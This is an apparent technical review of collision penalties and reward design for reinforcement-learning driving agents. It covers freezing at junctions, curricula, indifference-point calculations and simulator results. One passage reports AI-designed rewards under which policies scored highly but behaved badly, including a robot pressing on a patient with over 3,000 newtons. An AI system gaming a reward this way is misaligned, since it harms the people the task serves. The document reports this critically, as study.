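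### Starting from human driving

An agent that first learns to imitate human drivers can skip the stage at which it crashes most. Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Is All You Need*, used up to 6,000 hours of human driving in San Francisco. They first trained a network to predict what the human driver did, a method called behavioural cloning. Then they improved it by reinforcement learning, rewarding progress along the route and heavily penalising collisions, leaving the route, and running red lights or stop lines. Each of these failures also ended the episode.

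The cloned policy collided or left the route in 21.42% of ten-second test segments, and reinforcement learning cut this to 1.06%. Even before that training, it collided in only 9.5% of segments. If a crossing carried the same collision risk, entering would be worthwhile at any penalty below 9.5 times the goal reward. For a beginner that crashes in 80% of its attempts, the limit is 0.25 times the goal reward. The comparison is rough, because most of the test segments were ordinary city driving.

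Cloning can also protect against a pessimistic value function. Harmel and colleagues trained the value function on the rewards the human drivers would have received, so reinforcement learning began with estimates based on competent driving. A car that stands still earns no progress reward, so it does worse than those estimates. In the two-action example, staying put did better than estimated because crashes had lowered the agent's value estimate.

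In a separate experiment with a smaller network, Harmel and colleagues left out the cloning stage. The agent reached similar performance but needed many more steps, and both versions were still improving when training ended. Starting from human driving therefore saved time here but was not needed to get the car moving. The simulator may have discouraged freezing, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the learner did and could hit a car that stopped in their way. A simulated car waiting at a give-way line with nobody behind it does not face that risk.

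Harmel and colleagues also list results from an earlier paper, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., 2023). With reinforcement learning alone, the car covered 71.1% of the human driver's distance and failed in 5.60% of segments. Adding imitation raised progress to 87.6% and cut failures to 2.81%. Imitation alone gave 98.1% progress and 3.64% failures. The agent trained without human examples made the least progress and failed most often, as one would expect if penalties had discouraged it from driving before it learned to avoid crashes. But average progress doesn't show whether a few cars stopped altogether or many drove slowly.

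### Easier tasks first

Lighter traffic lowers the collision risk, so an agent early in training can gain from entering a junction, even with a collision penalty that would keep it out of a busy one. Training that moves from easy tasks to hard ones is called curriculum learning.

A car that usually enters the junction also gets more practice when conditions become harder, so it has far more chances to adapt before it stops entering. Suppose q is 99% in light traffic, and heavier traffic then reduces the value of entering to −0.4. At 100 episodes per update, q takes about 270 updates to fall to 50%, the same number it took to fall from 50% to 1% in the earlier case. But the car makes about 25,600 attempts during those updates, compared with 1,400 in the earlier case.

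Cornelisse and colleagues ran a similar test on their trained cars, moving the goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes with 27 cars, a situation rare in the training data. Success fell to 53.5%, and 41.7% of cars neither arrived nor had an accident. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, all the cars reached their goals. Cars that could already drive learned an unfamiliar manoeuvre quickly, but the experiment included no untrained cars for comparison.

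*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) tested a curriculum in CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads without other traffic. Over 500,000 steps, the routes grew from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres, and the reward gradually put more weight on following the route, driving smoothly and obeying traffic lights. Four versions of the agent, trained with both schedules, either one, or neither, then drove the same 100 long routes.

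| Changing reward weights | Growing route length | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| No | Yes | 72% |
| No | No | 55% |

Growing routes added 9 or 17 percentage points, depending on whether the reward weights also changed. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

One comparison agent, which had camera input and a fixed reward, reached its goal in only 2 of 20 episodes on the shortest routes. It crashed in 4, got stuck in 8 and ran out of time in 6. On the longest routes it crashed in 80% of episodes, so its early lack of progress was temporary. Saleem and Kim don't test what caused the early failure. Camera input alone does not explain it, because another agent with camera input but a different reward completed all of the shortest routes.

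### Penalties that grow

A designer can also start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. If waiting has no cost, entering pays as long as C is below (1 − p)G/p, which gives these limits for G = 1:

| Collision probability | Highest penalty at which entering pays |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The designer could measure the collision rate during training and keep C below the limit for that rate. A schedule based on elapsed time is simpler, but it can raise C faster than the agent learns. Either way, C should end at a realistic level, as Knox and colleagues argue.

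In *CuRLA*, Uppuluri, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in CARLA for 3,500 episodes on a road without exits. They followed a fixed schedule, introducing other traffic and a collision penalty only after the first 1,500 episodes. The penalty rose with the force of the collision, up to a maximum of 1. At each step the car could earn between 0 and 1 for staying centred, pointing along the road and driving at a good speed.

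They compared this agent with one that had traffic from the start but also received the collision penalty only after 1,500 episodes. A third agent used an older speed reward and never received the penalty.

| Agent | Laps in training | Laps in evaluation | Speed in training | Speed in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and penalty added later | 1.5 | 0.3 | 22 km/h | 6 km/h |
| Only penalty added later | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20 km/h | 5 km/h |
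| Older reward, no penalty | 1.5 | 0.3 | 14 km/h | 4 km/h |

Starting without traffic gave slightly longer and faster drives. The effect of delaying the penalty is unknown, because no agent had the penalty from the first episode. Uppuluri and colleagues don't report collision rates, so the faster agents may have crashed more often.

The evaluation speeds are very low for a target of 60 km/h, but they probably don't show how fast the fully trained agents drive. The curves are smoothed with a factor of 0.999, which normally averages over about 1,000 points. There were only about 350 evaluations, so the figures also largely reflect earlier stages of training.

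The rules of the task also discouraged freezing. An episode ended if the car stayed below 1 km/h for five seconds, and a stationary car earned nothing because the speed reward was multiplied by the other two. A car that stayed stopped therefore lost all future rewards, whether or not the collision penalty came late.

*CORAL* doesn't test a growing crash penalty either, because it keeps the penalty at 60 throughout training while the goal reward rises from about 75 on the shortest routes to more than 1,000 on the longest. The crash penalty therefore shrinks relative to the goal reward as training proceeds. Discounting offsets much of this, since at 20 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a goal reward 15 seconds away keeps only about 5% of its value. The agent also has a strong reason to keep moving, because the penalty for standing still grows to 1 per step in the first stage,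 and three seconds at that rate subtract as much as a crash.

### Training with many penalties at once

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* draws each car's penalty weight at random, as an alternative to a schedule. The network that drives the cars receives this weight as an input. Cars with low weights have little reason to avoid traffic, so they can keep practising when a heavily penalised beginner might stop. All the cars share one network, so the cautious ones can benefit from this experience.

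The weights affected how the cars drove. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1. If the weight made no difference, the figure would be about 19%. The network had therefore learned more and less careful driving styles without a separate agent for each.

Every car was given the maximum weight for the tests. In 63 constructed encounters at junctions and roundabouts, a car on the main road and a car on a side road were on course to collide. One car gave way each time, and there were no collisions. The car on the main road yielded in 59% of the encounters, so the cars had not learned the usual rule of priority. On routes in CARLA, however, cars became blocked in 17% of scenarios, in some cases because they stopped halfway through a tight turn that they had room to complete. The suggested explanation is that the training map contained no turns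 like these.

These results show that a single network can learn to drive through junctions under a range of penalties that includes the maximum. Without a comparison agent trained only on the maximum penalty, we can't tell whether the range prevented freezing. The cars also started with some speed and received a small reward for moving at 2.5 m/s or more, and both would have helped them get going.

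## What published driving rewards say about risk

A designer who increases a penalty during training needs a reason for its final value. Knox and colleagues audited the values that other researchers had chosen, publishing a preprint in 2021 and a journal article in 2023. The audit covers the same 19 papers that they searched for shaping rewards. These include every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They studied 10 of the papers closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they asked the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

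Collisions appear to be impossible in one of the 10 tasks. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted return from three kinds of drive: one where the car arrives, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first test is whether a reward ranks leaving a car parked above sending it to a certain collision. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake would prefer to leave it parked, but seven of the nine rewards give the collision a higher score.

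| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions and bends in a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junction without traffic lights (Isele and colleagues) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, original CARLA benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, starting from imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
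| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The rewards use different scales, so only the order within a row matters. The first crash figure differs from the −516 in the audit's appendix. The reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value reproduces the audit's final result for this task.

In the roundabout task, the car receives a reward every tenth of a second equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5. A collision subtracts 10, which the car regains in about 0.2 seconds at 5 m/s. The car also loses 0.1 per step, or 50 in total if it stands still until the time limit, so even a crash in the first second scores better than not moving. Abouelazm and colleagues take a similar case from the audit, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car may do better by driving into it than by waiting.

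Even rewards this lenient could teach a car to stay parked, because an untrained car usually crashes long before the halfway point that the test assumes. In the town task that starts from imitation, the car earns its speed in km/h every tenth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crash subtracts 1,100, mostly for a second spent in the opposite lane. A car needs 1.8 seconds to earn this back at 60 km/h and 11 seconds at 10 km/h. An untrained car that crashes before earning back the penalty ends up with less than a parked one, even though a competent driver would earn 36,000.

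*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a reward that subtracts 200 for a collision and adds the car's speed at each step. It also penalizes speeds above 8 m/s. About 25 steps at 8 m/s offset the collision penalty. The reward subtracts another 0.1 per step to keep the car from standing still, but a moving car loses the same 0.1, so this term matters only if the car's actions change the length of the episode.

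Another term in that reward subtracts 200 at every step in which the time to collision is below a safety threshold. A car that stays below the threshold for five steps loses 1,000, five times the collision penalty, even if it never collides. In dense traffic, this term could discourage entering a junction more than the collision penalty does.

### The risk at which driving stops paying

Two rewards pass the first test, one for driving in a crowd and one from Isele and colleagues. The second test uses each reward's indifference point to measure how much collision risk the reward allows. It relies on an axiom of utility theory. When three outcomes are ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Here the gamble is driving, and the middle outcome is staying parked.

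Knox and colleagues solve for the chance of success at which the two are equal. In terms of the collision probability p, the indifference point is

p = (return from arriving − return from staying) / (return from arriving − return from crashing).

With returns of G, 0 and −C, this is the threshold G/(G + C) derived earlier. To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance:

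kilometres per collision = ((1 − p)/p + 0.5) × route length.

The first term, (1 − p)/p, is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. With G = 1 and C = 10, p is 1/11, so there are ten successful trips per crash. On a route of 0.1 km, the indifference point is 10.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 km per collision.

For the junction reward from Isele and colleagues, the audit assumes a path six lanes wide, or about 0.02 km, and a crossing time of four seconds. The time penalty is 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing therefore earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway costs 10 plus 0.1 for time, and a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1. The indifference point is

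p = (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.165.

That is about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per collision. The time penalty more than halves this indifference point, which would be 0.26 km if the car lost nothing by staying put.

The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v metres per second, or about 2,300 at the car's average speed. Even with this penalty, driving is worth a crash risk of up to 3.8%, because the route is only 40 metres long and standing still until the time limit loses 120.

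The other seven rewards have no indifference point. Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked, so no collision risk would make staying parked the better choice in this test.

### Human crash rates as a yardstick

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with crash rates for American drivers. For a rough estimate of how often drunk teenagers crash, they take the rate of police-reported crashes among 16–17-year-olds and multiply it by 37, an estimate of the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. The result is roughly one crash per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this, and even under the strictest, a driver that crashes about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the racing game doesn't belong in this comparison, because nobody expects real-world safety from it.

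The comparison is somewhat unfair to the junction tasks, because they cover only a few metres, all of them dangerous, while human drivers cover many easy kilometres between junctions. But even if the drunk teenager met only one junction per kilometre and had every crash at a junction, the rate would be one crash in 2,000 crossings, compared with about one in six at the indifference point of the reward from Isele and colleagues.

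How large would C have to be to meet a human standard? Cornelisse and colleagues, in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite two crash rates for human drivers. One is a crash every 24,800 km for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The other is a police-reported crash every 800,000 km across the United States. If staying parked earns nothing, these are the penalties, in multiples of G, that put the indifference point at each distance:

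| Distance per crash | 0.02 km route | 0.1 km route | 1 km route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 24,800 km | 1,240,000 | 248,000 | 24,800 |
| 800,000 km | 40,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 800,000 |

The two human figures differ by a factor of 32, so the designer has to decide which crashes the penalty covers. If a single C applies to every contact, however slight, the designer should not set it from a rate that counts only police-reported crashes.

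With C at 24,800 times G on a 1 km route, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked only if the chance of a collision is below about 0.004%. Staying parked is therefore better for a beginner that crashes in 80% of its attempts, and also for many trained agents. The self-play cars in GPUDrive collided in 0.44% of cases on unseen scenes. If every collision ended the trip, staying parked would be better for them at any C above about 226 times G.

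Matching C to an ordinary driver's crash rate is probably too strict. People who drive at that rate evidently think the trip is worth the risk, so their indifference point must be at a higher risk. Knox and colleagues offer only rough bounds for society as a whole. The law forbids drunk driving but lets sober 16-year-olds drive, which suggests that the acceptable risk is between the risks of those two groups. Even the lenient end of that range requires a penalty of about 2,000 times G on a 1 km route, far more than a beginner can cope with.

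### The objection that high penalties freeze learning

A designer can object that a reward that passes the second test is useless for training, because the agent will learn not to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or adding shaping rewards and keeping them separate from the true reward.

They mainly argue that the true reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the current agent drives. They propose fixing the collision penalty in the true reward at a level that would be acceptable on real roads and adding a temporary shaping reward, which cancels most of the penalty at first and shrinks to zero as the agent improves.

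If the true penalty is 24,800 and G is 1, the effective penalty must stay below 0.25 for a beginner that crashes in 80% of its attempts. The shaping reward must therefore offset more than 24,799.75 of the penalty for every collision. At a crash rate of 1%, the limit is 99, still only 0.4% of the true penalty, so most of the increase in the effective penalty has to come after the car already drives better than many published agents.

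The proposal has not had a proper test, because the experiments with delayed or growing penalties did not isolate their effect on freezing. Rare crashes with huge penalties also make the return very noisy. For a driver exactly at the indifference point in this example, the standard deviation of the return is about 157 times G. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 G would take about 2.5 million trips. At 90 steps per trip, that single estimate would use more than a fifth of the billion steps in the GPUDrive run. A designer could reduce the noise in the estimate by measuring the collision rate separately, but the algorithm would still have to learn from the noisy returns.

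### Tuning by trial and error

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

This practice may explain why the published penalties are so low. A car that won't move is an obvious failure, and lowering C is an easy way to get it going. A penalty that is too low is harder to notice, because the resulting crashes look like unfinished training. Knox and colleagues observe that low collision penalties partly dealt with the difficulty of exploration in the papers they reviewed, though they don't claim that the teams arrived at their values this way. If designers fix rewards that freeze their cars before they publish, published rewards will also include fewer such cases than designers encounter.

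Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. A collision penalty low enough that a partly trained agent still drives would then be too low for the fully trained one, but the designer would have no visible reason to raise it.

They do consider trial and error acceptable in two cases. Designers may tune shaping rewards this way, because shaping is part of the training method. They may also revise the true reward if watching the agent has changed their view of good performance. Lowering C to make a car move fits neither case unless the designer declares the reduction to be shaping.

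In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the practice in a small grid where an agent has to keep itself fed. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 between the two.

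Some rewards also worked with one learning algorithm and failed with another. One produced an average score of 232,055 with the first and 107 with the second. This suggests that a collision penalty that gets one driving agent through a roundabout may stop an agent with a different algorithm or discount factor from entering it, although nobody has shown this with the grid experiment's methods.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for the same task. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed to do the task properly in at least some layouts. One participant gave +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, to reward partial progress. Under that reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink for ever. A car that gets a bonus for every step without a collision can similarly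 collect a steady reward by staying somewhere safe.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were far apart. Similarly, a designer who tunes C in light traffic could end up with a car that refuses to enter busier junctions.

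Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The grid is far simpler than driving and the sessions were short, but the participants knew exactly what counted as success, which people designing driving rewards usually don't.

Language models can now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes several rewards, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most promising one. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, as human designers do. The tasks involve robots, and the results are a reason not to trust the score used to choose the winner. Nine learned policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for making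 a humanoid robot walk or crawl, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

If the designer of a driving agent used such a method and scored agents only by how often they arrived, a refusal and a crash would count equally as failures. Nothing in the score would then keep the collision penalty high. To prevent this, the designer has to decide separately how many refusals are as bad as one crash.

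*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward matches a person's preferences between distributions of outcomes. For a junction, one could ask a person whether 999 crossings and one crash are better than 1,000 refusals, then check whether the reward gives the preferred option a higher return. The result may be misleading if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

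### What a stopped car costs

All the audit's results depend on the value of not driving. Knox and colleagues chose the most harmless version, a car that stays where it was last parked. Four of the nine rewards give this car zero. One gives it 25, because a stationary car still receives a quarter of the speed term's maximum. For the motorway task, Knox and colleagues note that stopping on the road would be unsafe and assume instead that nobody sends the car out.

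A car that refuses to enter a junction from a give-way line holds up the vehicles behind it and may be hit from the rear. Knox and colleagues include people in other cars among those whose interests the reward should cover, and they warn that leaving out an outcome amounts to indifference to it. By that standard, a reward that gives zero to a car blocking a junction is incomplete.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of requests delayed the replies. Its explanation does not involve a collision penalty, so the incident is evidence only that stopped cars can disrupt traffic.

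The danger of stopping can be added to the indifference point. Let s be the chance that another vehicle hits the car while it waits, and suppose that such a crash carries the same penalty C. Entering then pays if

p < (G + W + sC)/(G + C).

With G = 1, W = 0 and C = 24,800, the limit is 0.004% if stopping is perfectly safe (s = 0). If s is 0.1%, the limit rises to 0.104%, about 26 times as high. As C grows, the limit approaches s, so however large the penalty, the car should enter if crossing is less likely to cause a crash than staying put. In a simulator that puts no traffic behind the car, s is zero, so the limit approaches zero as C grows.

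W should include delay to other people. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add up crashes, delays and completed trips without inventing weights. They were surprised by how many of the figures already exist. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

With made-up but plausible amounts, suppose a completed trip is worth $10 and an average collision costs $20,000. Compared with staying parked at no cost, driving is worthwhile if the collision risk is below 0.05%. Now suppose the car is already at the junction and refusing to enter would delay 30 vehicles by ten minutes each. At $20 per vehicle-hour, that delay costs $100, so entering is worthwhile if the risk is below 0.55%. At a risk between these two thresholds, the same driver would be right to stay parked at home but also right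 to enter the junction once there.

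## Simulator measurements of agents that do not enter

A low collision rate can mean that an agent drives well or that it seldom enters the junction. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a learned driver with a hand-written rule that lets the car enter only if other vehicles are at least a set distance away. The figures below are averages over light, medium and heavy traffic, with 3,000 episodes for each.

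| Driver | Arrived | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 25 m | 45.6% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Rule, 20 m | 73.2% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| Rule, 15 m | 83.1% | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| Rule, 10 m | 78.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Learned driver | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |

The learned driver crashes about as often as a car following the 15-metre rule, but the car following the rule runs out of time in nearly one episode in six. The 25-metre rule would rank best by collision rate alone, although the car fails to get through more than half the time under it. Arrivals alone are no better as a measure, because the 10-metre and 15-metre rules differ by only five points in arrivals, but the car crashes eight times as often under the 10-metre rule.

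*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) counts an episode as a success only if the car reaches its goal without a collision, and finds this success rate more informative than the collision rate. On scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, its best driver collided slightly more often than an ordinary self-play driver (2.25% against 1.92%) but completed more trips without a collision. The extra collisions came from failed attempts to reach the goal.

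A score like this counts a refusal and a crash as equally bad, so it can rank the more dangerous driver higher. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a driver trained by imitation outscored its self-play version in the hardest group of tests. The self-play version was more cautious, gave way to other vehicles and often got stuck. Its collisions happened at 1.95 m/s on average, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation driver. The same car has about seven times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

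Reward curves are even harder to interpret. In *Optimizing Roundabout Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning with Safety and Comfort Constraints*, Nadar and Härri trained a car to enter a roundabout in CARLA and introduced penalties for risky entries at episode 600. The total reward dropped and then recovered over about 800 episodes, which they take as evidence that the car had learned to respect safe gaps. But the reward function also favours braking when necessary, so a car that had learned to stay at the line might also have recovered some reward. They report only reward, speed and jerk curves, which aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

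### What counts as freezing

Cao and Yun avoid this problem by reporting arrivals, collisions and freezing separately, but their freezing rate counts late and blocked cars as well as refusals.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) attributed 33% of their driver's infractions in CARLA to gridlocks that the simulator's own traffic had caused. A freezing rate would count a car stuck in such a gridlock the same as one that refused to enter an empty roundabout.

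A tester could distinguish refusals to enter from other time-outs by recording whether the car crossed the give-way line, whether anything blocked its path, and how many gaps it passed up that a competent driver would have taken.

### Freezing under three algorithms

Cao and Yun compared three learning algorithms in the roundabout described earlier and at an intersection. At the intersection, the car has 13 seconds to turn left across a road with priority, and it can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. It receives +1 for driving at top speed, +1 for arriving and −5 for a collision.

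The first algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), estimates the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are policy-gradient methods, and PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy. Cao and Yun trained each algorithm five times for 60,000 episodes in each scenario, then tested it over 10,000 episodes.

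| Junction | Algorithm | Arrived | Crashed | Froze | Crashes as a share of arrivals and crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | DQN | 34.0% | 14.7% | 51.3% | 30% |
| Roundabout | A2C | 46.4% | 7.2% | 46.5% | 13% |
| Roundabout | PPO | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 22% |
| Intersection | DQN | 29.2% | 56.9% | 13.9% | 66% |
| Intersection | A2C | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% | 66% |
| Intersection | PPO | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% | 64% |

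The last column, calculated from the published rates, leaves out the frozen episodes. At the roundabout, DQN had a lower collision rate than PPO (14.7% against 20.5%), but it crashed in a larger share of the episodes in which it did not freeze. Its lower collision rate therefore came from staying out, as Cao and Yun also suspected. A2C had the lowest rate in the last column, but it froze in almost half its episodes and may have entered only when the traffic was easy.

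Cars froze less at the intersection than at the other junction under all three algorithms, even though the intersection's collision penalty, C, was five times as large. The size of C alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a car will freeze. This doesn't show that large penalties prevent freezing, because the junctions, the available actions and the speed rewards also differed.

The ratio of C to G doesn't predict the results either. At the intersection, where G = 1 and C = 5, entering has a positive expected reward only if the collision risk is below 17%, ignoring the speed reward. PPO never froze in the tests, even though it crashed in 64% of its episodes there. Its average reward from arrivals and crashes was 0.36 − 5 × 0.64, or about −2.8 per episode, while a car that stood still would have received zero.

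The speed reward may explain this. If the car receives it at every step, as in highway-env's default settings, three steps at top speed per episode are enough to make up the difference. The freezing rates of PPO and A2C at the intersection fell to about zero within 15,000 training episodes.

At the roundabout, entering has a positive expected reward if the crash risk is below 50%, again leaving out the speed reward. DQN crashed in 30% of the episodes it finished, so those episodes averaged 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. It still froze in half of all episodes. The episodes it finished may have been easier than the rest, but PPO crashed in only about a fifth of its episodes and froze in 5%, so most of the traffic was manageable.

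A2C and PPO were trained with the same roundabout reward, yet their freezing rates differed by 41 percentage points. PPO makes smaller changes to its policy, which may have kept a few early crashes from making the agent stop entering, though Cao and Yun did not test this.

### A different network with the same reward

The second version of Cao and Yun's hesitant driver used DQN with an attention network, which gives more weight to the most relevant vehicles. The reward and other training settings stayed the same.

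| Junction | Network | Arrived | Crashed | Froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Ordinary | 34.0% | 14.7% | 51.3% |
| Roundabout | Attention | 83.9% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Intersection | Ordinary | 29.2% | 56.9% | 13.9% |
| Intersection | Attention | 52.6% | 14.6% | 32.9% |

At the roundabout, nearly all the freezing disappeared even though the collision penalty was not reduced. Cao and Yun suggest that the car moved forward more readily because it had better information about the surrounding vehicles. A designer who had lowered C to get the ordinary network moving would have been changing the reward to fix a perception problem.

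At the intersection, the attention driver froze more than twice as often as the ordinary driver, but it drove better overall. Its collision rate was 42 percentage points lower, its arrival rate was 23 points higher, and its freezing rate was 19 points higher, at 32.9%. When crashes between other vehicles blocked the road, the ordinary driver ran into the wrecks, while the attention driver stopped and waited until time ran out. Cao and Yun don't say how often this happened, so it is unknown how much of the freezing was real refusal to enter.

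Freezing also seems to have varied between training runs with the same algorithm and reward. For the five networks trained as the ordinary DQN driver, the freezing rate at the roundabout had a standard deviation of 10.3 points between batches of 100 test episodes. Chance alone would produce about 5 points if all the batches had the same underlying rate, so the networks probably differed.

The contrast is greater for a second version of the attention network, which froze in 6.2% of roundabout episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. These figures would fit, for example, one network that froze in about a quarter of its episodes and four that froze in 1% or 2%. Researchers who train only one agent at each penalty could easily mistake this chance variation between networks for an effect of the penalty.

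### Drivers with adjustable caution

The learned driver in *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* has an aggressiveness setting between 0 and 1, which is drawn at random for each training episode. The penalties for danger depend on α, which is 1 minus the aggressiveness. The driver loses 0.002α at each step for following too closely, 0.005α for cutting in front of a car in the roundabout, and 0.2 + 1.8α for a crash. The crash penalty ranges from 2 at the most cautious setting to 0.2 at the most aggressive. At every setting, the driver receives +1 for arriving and −1 for running out of time.

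Because of the time-out penalty, entering has a higher expected reward than refusing at any collision risk below 67%, even at the most cautious setting (G = 1, W = 1 and C = 2). Above an aggressiveness of about 0.56, the penalty for a crash is smaller than the penalty for a time-out.

On a second, unfamiliar roundabout, a car that always went ahead regardless of traffic crashed in 32.4% of episodes and arrived in the rest. Even with C set to 2, this policy would average about +0.03 from arrivals and crashes, compared with −1 for a car that waited until the end.

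As aggressiveness increased, average speed rose and the share of successful episodes fell because the car crashed more often. The published graph shows speed and success at each setting but does not separate crashes from time-outs. It also can't isolate the effect of C, because the aggressiveness setting changes the smaller penalties for danger too. The result shows that penalties can control how cautiously a car drives within a range where refusing to enter is never the best policy for a reasonably competent driver.

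A2C trained with the same reward had the opposite problem and learned to enter regardless of traffic. In Cao and Yun's roundabout, where the reward lists no penalty for running out of time, A2C froze in 46.5% of episodes. The time-out penalty may explain part of the difference, but the two simulators and the actions available to the agents were also very different.

Imperfect perception caused time-outs even with that penalty. When the experimenters added errors to the positions and sizes of other vehicles and to the car's own path, the learned driver ran out of time in 5.8% of episodes, up from zero, and crashed in 4.3%. Further training with these errors cut time-outs to 1.2% and crashes to 2.1%. As with Cao and Yun's attention network, the car got stuck less often without a smaller collision penalty.

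The study also used human judgments to assess whether a car should have entered. Ten people watched recordings of traffic at a real roundabout and chose when they would go. Any two of them agreed in 80–95% of frames, and the learned driver matched three composite human drivers, from cautious to bold, in 81–85%. Because every frame counts equally, long stretches in which waiting was obviously right could produce high agreement even if the driver missed some of the usable gaps. Counting only the moments at which most people would have entered would be a better test for refusal to enter.

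*Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* adjusts caution without changing the reward. During training, one of the car's inputs is the fraction of its allotted time that has elapsed, and a time-out and a crash each carry a penalty of 1. After training, the experimenters replace this input with a value they choose. A value near 1 makes the car drive faster and take more risks, because it normally means that a time-out is close, while a value near 0 makes the car more willing to give way.

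Over 5,000 episodes per setting, both speed and crashes increased with the value. The car's caution therefore depended on how close the time-out penalty appeared, as well as on the collision penalty.

### The value of running out of time

Time-out rates are hard to compare between experiments because designers assign very different values to a time-out. *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) gives +1 for success, −1 for failure and +0.5 for running out of time after 25 seconds. The designers chose a positive value so that a car that timed out would still have a positive total after comfort penalties. This makes waiting a reasonable choice for a weak driver, because entering has a higher expected reward than waiting only if the collision risk is below (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 1), or 25%.

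*Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (2018) uses penalties of 2 for a collision and 0.1 for a time-out, and a reward for success that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the time limit. Under this reward, a car that could cross immediately should accept a collision risk of up to 37%. Near the end, when crossing earns almost nothing, it should accept at most 5%. A car that has waited a long time therefore has more reason to keep waiting, whereas human drivers often get impatient.

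The following comparison ignores discounting and any terms for speed, comfort and near misses.

| Reward | Arrive | Crash | Time-out | Highest risk at which entering pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Yun, roundabout | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cao and Yun, intersection | 1 | −5 | 0 | 17% |
| *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion*, most cautious | 1 | −2 | −1 | 67% |
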